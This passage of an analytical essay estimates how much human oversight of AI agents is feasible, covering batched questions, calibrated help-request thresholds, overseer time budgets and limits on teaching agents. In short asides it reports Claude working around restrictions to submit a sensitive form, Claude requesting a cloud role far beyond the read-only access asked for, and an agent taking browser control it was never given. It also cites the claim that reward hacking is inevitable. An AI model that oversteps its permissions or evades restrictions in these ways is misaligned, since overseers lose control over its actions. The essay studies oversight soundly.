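An agent can also save up its questions and ask them together. This reduces the number of interruptions, though not the number of judgements. Suppose each interruption wastes a minute of the overseer's time, and each answer takes ten seconds. Answering 200 unrelated questions one at a time then takes 3.9 hours, while answering them in ten batches of 20 takes 43 minutes.

Batching saves less when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the robot that uses binary search to find the highest acceptable speed to within 1/1,024 of the range asks one question at a time. If it asks b questions at once, the best it can do is divide the range into b + 1 equal parts and learn which part contains the limit.

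| Interruptions | Questions each time | Total questions | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | Nearly 3 hours |

Small batches are worthwhile here, even though they include some questions the robot would otherwise have skipped. One large batch wastes nearly all its questions. The same applies to permissions. In the office where every route went through door 2, a "no" about the door made the questions about the boxes pointless.

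Batching also requires that the agent's actions can wait for review. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem holds back all changes until the user reviews them together, so the agent can keep working in the meantime. Saunders and colleagues suggest that, in environments that don't need an immediate response, the program could block a suspicious action and send it to a person to judge later. Neither approach would work for a robot that has to decide immediately whether to brake. As with plans, nobody seems to have directly measured whether people catch more dangerous actions in a batch than in separate prompts.

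### Calibrated thresholds for asking

Many agents ask when their confidence is low, but a language model's confidence can be badly wrong. In Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), *Robots That Ask For Help*, the robot uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a threshold with a guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect about 400 example tasks and label the right action in each.
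2. For every example, a language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The researchers find a cutoff that the right action's score reaches in, say, 85% of examples, with a small safety margin.
3. In a new task, the robot keeps every action whose score reaches the cutoff. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both reach the cutoff and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.95 and 0.02, and the robot would go ahead. For a task with several steps, the researchers use the lowest score the right action gets at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

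The method achieved its target success rates with 10% to 24% less help than simpler methods, but it still asked many questions. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, while a simpler method with about the same success rate asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. Most of the questions were probably needed, because the robot succeeded only 38% of the time without help. Labelling the 400 examples took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

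In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) reduce the number of questions by training the language model to leave fewer actions above the cutoff. They tested the method on simple missions in a grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key.

| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, new training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
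| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

The new training removes nearly three-quarters of the questions at the loosest target but only about 7% at the strictest, so it helps least where safety matters most. The method used 4,000 missions for training and 400 for calibration. Labeling them all by hand, at the speed of Ren and colleagues' multi-step examples, would take about 44 hours.

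Other successors change what they calibrate. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a model that checks a robot's possible actions and can also reject all of them. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting expert help by running complete tasks and counting failures, which accounts for small mistakes that lead to trouble several steps later.

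The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly whenever the robot asks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it also holds only on average, and only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples. Because the guarantee is an average, a robot could meet a 99.9% target and still fail on every dangerous task if only one task in 10,000 is dangerous. Designers could calibrate on dangerous tasks alone, but with n examples, the basic method can't meet a target above n/(n + 1) unless the robot always asks. A 99.9% target would therefore require at least 999 labelled dangerous tasks.

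## When asking stops being feasible

Overseers have only so many working hours, which limits how many of an agent's actions they can judge. Let A be the number of actions the agent takes in a day, f the share that it refers to a person, s the seconds that each answer takes, and r the number of people who judge each question. All this work has to fit into H, the total number of seconds that the overseers work in a day:

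A × f × s × r ≤ H

Suppose a group of agents takes 100,000 actions a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, about as long as people needed with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. One overseer working six hours a day can give 720 answers, so the agents can refer at most 0.72% of their actions. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, catching 99% of dangerous commands would take 32 people judging each question, and six hours split among them would cover only 22 or 23 questions.

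| Actions a day | Most that one overseer can judge | With 32 reviewers per question and the same total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% | 2.25% |
| 10,000 | 7.2% | 0.225% |
| 100,000 | 0.72% | 0.0225% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072% | 0.00225% |

The office robot, which makes 1,000 decisions a day, is in the first row. With ten numbers per situation, the better worst-case bound allows questions on up to 56% of its decisions in the first year, and its overseer would have time to answer them all. For agents in the last row, the overseer has time to answer questions on fewer than one action in a thousand.

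The inequality accounts for the overseer's time but not their attention. An overseer who answers 720 questions in six hours gets a new one every 30 seconds, and Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. If each overseer should judge no more than 50 questions a day, the share of 100,000 actions that the agent can ask about falls from 0.72% to 0.05%. That limit may be too strict for trained overseers, since mammography specialists read dozens of cases in a row without getting much worse.

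All such counts also assume that the agent will stop and ask, but it may not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

### Phones that would have asked all day

Phone makers faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people Android phones modified to record every time an app tried to use something protected by a permission, such as the user's location or the internet connection. The participants used these as their main phones for a week, and the phones recorded 27 million requests, or about 107,000 per person per day.

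Nobody wanted phones to ask about all of these. An earlier proposal was for them to ask about only 12 sensitive permissions, which cover location, browser history and text messages. The table shows how long a user would have spent answering questions at ten seconds each.

| What the phone asks about | Questions a day | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every protected request | 107,000 | 298 hours |
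| Requests under the 12 sensitive permissions | 11,598 | 32 hours |
| Only those that exposed sensitive data | 5,111 | 14 hours |
| Only those that exposed data while the user could tell the app was running | 1,155 | 3 hours |

Even the third row amounts to one question every 17 seconds, day and night, which Wijesekera and colleagues concluded was still far too many. The last row is more manageable but leaves out the requests users are least likely to know about. Sixty percent of all protected requests came while the screen was off.

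Asking once per app about each sensitive ability would have kept the number of questions manageable. Participants used 91 apps that drew on at least one of the four sensitive abilities, so 364 questions would have been enough to cover them all. iPhones already worked this way at the time, asking only on the first request. But one answer covers many situations only if the user would give the same answer in all of them. Wijesekera and colleagues object to asking only once because a user may reasonably let an app access their location while they are using it, and then be surprised that it still does so after they have put the phone away.

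The participants did care about the answers. When shown screenshots of what they had been doing at the time of 423 requests, they said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. A learned reviewer is therefore better suited to phone permissions than to dangerous commands. If 35% of answers are "no", each answer carries up to 0.93 bits, so a program could learn a user's wishes from relatively few answers. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest a program that does this and asks only when it predicts that a request would surprise the user.

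### How much today's agents do

Nobody appears to have published how many actions a typical AI agent takes in a day. Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day for a single coding agent. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 300 prompts would need two and a half hours. That fits within the budget, but few people would want an assistant that took up so much of their day.

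*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They produced about two billion tokens (word fragments). If they ran a command or edited a file once every 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they took two million actions, or 19 per second. At 30 seconds per action, judging them all would have occupied about 580 people for the whole 28.7 hours. Instead, an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

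Reading the records afterwards isn't feasible either. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 2,000 working years.

People already supervise agents less closely on longer jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these estimates and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

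### What more staff can't fix

Some questions have to be answered faster than anyone can respond, however many overseers a company hires. People in Cakmak and Thomaz's study took 3.3 seconds on average to say whether a robot's motion was right. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 46 metres in that time. Software can act much faster than a person can answer. At its fastest, the Facebook app on the phones in the 2015 study checked for an internet connection nearly five times a second.

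Delays also add up when each action depends on the one before. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the proof team had a personal overseer who answered every question in 30 seconds. If each agent asked one question for each of its 2,000 actions, it would have spent almost 17 hours waiting, and the job would have taken about 45 hours instead of 29, even with another thousand overseers.

That delay would be acceptable for a proof, but an agent that waits will often lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. It predicts that some of these institutions will be left entirely to agents because agents will outcompete people on speed or cost.

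Other questions require knowledge the overseer doesn't have, so more time to answer wouldn't help. In an incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that grants full control of the whole account. The classifier caught the mismatch. An overseer who didn't know what that role allowed would have seen a request about billing access and probably approved it, and adding more overseers with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't have helped.

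Experts can judge more kinds of actions, but they are scarce and slow. Anthropic notes that code is comparatively easy to test, while an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort to check. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check a contract clause instead of 30 seconds, the checking time s rises 20-fold, so the lawyer can judge only one-twentieth as large a share of the agent's actions.

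Sometimes a program can do the checking. The proof team's work ran to nearly two million lines, which would take a person more than a working year to read at five seconds a line. A program called Lean checks every step instead, so people only need to confirm that the final theorem means what they think it means. No comparable program can check whether a customer will find an email insulting.

Finally, extra overseers don't help with hazards nobody thought to list, because the agent never asks about them. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, gives a harmless example. He asked a coding agent to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, and left the room. When he came back, the agent had opened his browser and was navigating to the right part of the page. He hadn't told it to use a browser, and had been fairly sure it couldn't control one that way. If he had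 written a list of permissions beforehand, he probably wouldn't have mentioned browser control.

A designer can have the agent ask about any action not on its permitted list, as Zhang and colleagues' agent does with unknown features. This helps if the agent can recognise that an action is new. It also raises f, the share of actions the agent refers to its overseers, most of all for capable agents that keep finding new ways to do things.

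### Lower bounds for many tasks

An overseer might avoid most of these questions by teaching the agent in advance everything it needs to know. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) and its final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), work out the minimum communication this requires.

In Nayebi's model, a group of N people and AI agents faces M tasks. Each task has a function that gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The members start with different beliefs about the world, so they expect different values. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect values within ε of each other on every task. Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method of reaching this agreement needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, even if every member is honest, perfectly rational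 and able to compute anything instantly.

The N² in this formula is doubtful. The proof counts what each pair has to exchange separately, but members of the group broadcast their messages, so a single message can inform everyone. With one overseer and one agent this problem doesn't arise, and the bound is of order M × log(1/ε).

That is the same as the minimum for learning d separate numbers, with tasks in place of numbers. An accuracy of 0.001 takes about ten yes/no answers per task, so an overseer who gives 720 answers a day can teach the agent about 72 tasks a day. If each of the 1,048,576 states in the 20-feature office needed its own objective, the teaching would take 40 years of daily answers.

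Whether the bound matters in practice depends mainly on how many tasks are separate. Nayebi constructs unrelated tasks, so an answer about one is useless for the rest. Real tasks overlap a great deal. Somebody who doesn't want an agent to delete a colleague's files probably doesn't want it to overwrite them either. An agent built on a language model has also been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want before it asks its overseer anything. Information from any source counts toward the bound, and text is far easier to get than an overseer's time.

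Nayebi also proves a larger bound that grows with the number of states. It applies to methods in which the members first align their beliefs about the world and each message changes those beliefs only slightly. An agent asking permission to open a door doesn't have to agree with its overseer about the whole world, so we can infer little from this bound about how many such questions it must ask.

Nayebi calculates that two members with limited computing power might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to settle a single task. This figure is an upper limit for one particular method, and it applies when the members must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. A better method might need far fewer steps.

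The most useful of these results for an overseer concerns rare events. If two members' beliefs differ only about something with a one-in-a-million chance, a method that samples situations at random needs on the order of a million samples to detect the difference. Nayebi concludes that in large environments "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that some agents will always find ways to score well that their overseers wouldn't want. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that every sampling method fails in some case. But the practical advice is sensible, which is that overseers should agree on a small set of values and concentrate on the situations where safety is at stake instead of covering everything evenly.

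### Asking only about what can't be undone

If overseers follow that advice, asking may remain feasible even at high volumes. Most of what agents do is harmless or easy to reverse. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of those it examined. For 100,000 actions a day, that is 800 questions, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to answer, or about a quarter of a second per action. This is just over the limit for one overseer, but two could manage it easily.

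But somebody or something has to pick out those 800 actions. If a classifier also flags 5% of the reversible ones by mistake, it adds 4,960 questions, and the work takes eight overseers instead of two. Any irreversible action it misses goes ahead without a question. The 0.8% figure is based on Claude's judgement of individual actions without the rest of the session, and a series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result.

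Careful answers also take more people than quick ones. The 800 questions would take 36 overseers with 32 reviewers per question, but five with four reviewers per question. Four would be enough if each reviewer matched the catch rate of Hossain and colleagues' best screen and the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

A defender of asking can reply that many irreversible actions don't need a panel, or even a question. Most emails to customers are routine, and a program can hold the others for an hour in case someone objects, which makes sending them reversible. Designers can also restrict what an agent can access. The news site Forkast reports that running Claude Code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, reduced its permission prompts by 84%. They can forbid other actions entirely. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants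 to do that has to run the command personally or leave the mode that uses the classifier. If such measures removed nine-tenths of the 800 questions, a panel of 32 people could judge all of the remaining 80, and each person would spend only 40 minutes a day.

The measures work best when the agent can wait, but even patient agents need overseers with time to spare. If questions arrive at random and answers take 30 seconds on average, a standard queueing formula gives these waits:

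| Share of the overseer's time spent answering | Average wait before the overseer starts on a question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 99% | 50 minutes |

The formula assumes that the time per answer varies a lot. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long. An agent with other work can wait a few minutes for an answer. If it works at night and its only overseer doesn't, some questions will go unanswered until morning. Such delays make it infeasible to ask before trading in a market where prices change by the second, but the agent can still ask before deleting a database.

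The defender's last argument is that high-stakes work is a small part of what agents do. Despite its classifier's results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In its study of agents' actions, Anthropic found few that were both risky and highly autonomous, and some of the riskiest looked like security tests. However, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to reverse. The study also includes agents that retrieve patients' medical records and move reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic expects more uses like these, so the share of actions that need a question may well rise along with the total number of actions.

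Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, on the grounds that experienced users watch their agents and step in when necessary. Newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit from looser rules, though the behaviour it describes is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be corrected. This kind of supervision protects much less against a single irreversible action. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute may find that the agent has already finished.

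If the share of actions that need a person stays at 0.8%, the number of overseers has to grow as fast as the number of actions. A million actions a day would take 12 overseers, which a company doing that much work could probably afford, but a billion would take about 11,000. Some kinds of work avoid this growth. The thousand agents in the proof team had no internet access, and only the final proof mattered, which a computer could check, so another thousand agents wouldn't have needed more overseers. But a thousand agents that answer customers' emails send every result to somebody outside, so doubling the team doubles the number of messages that nobody can take back.
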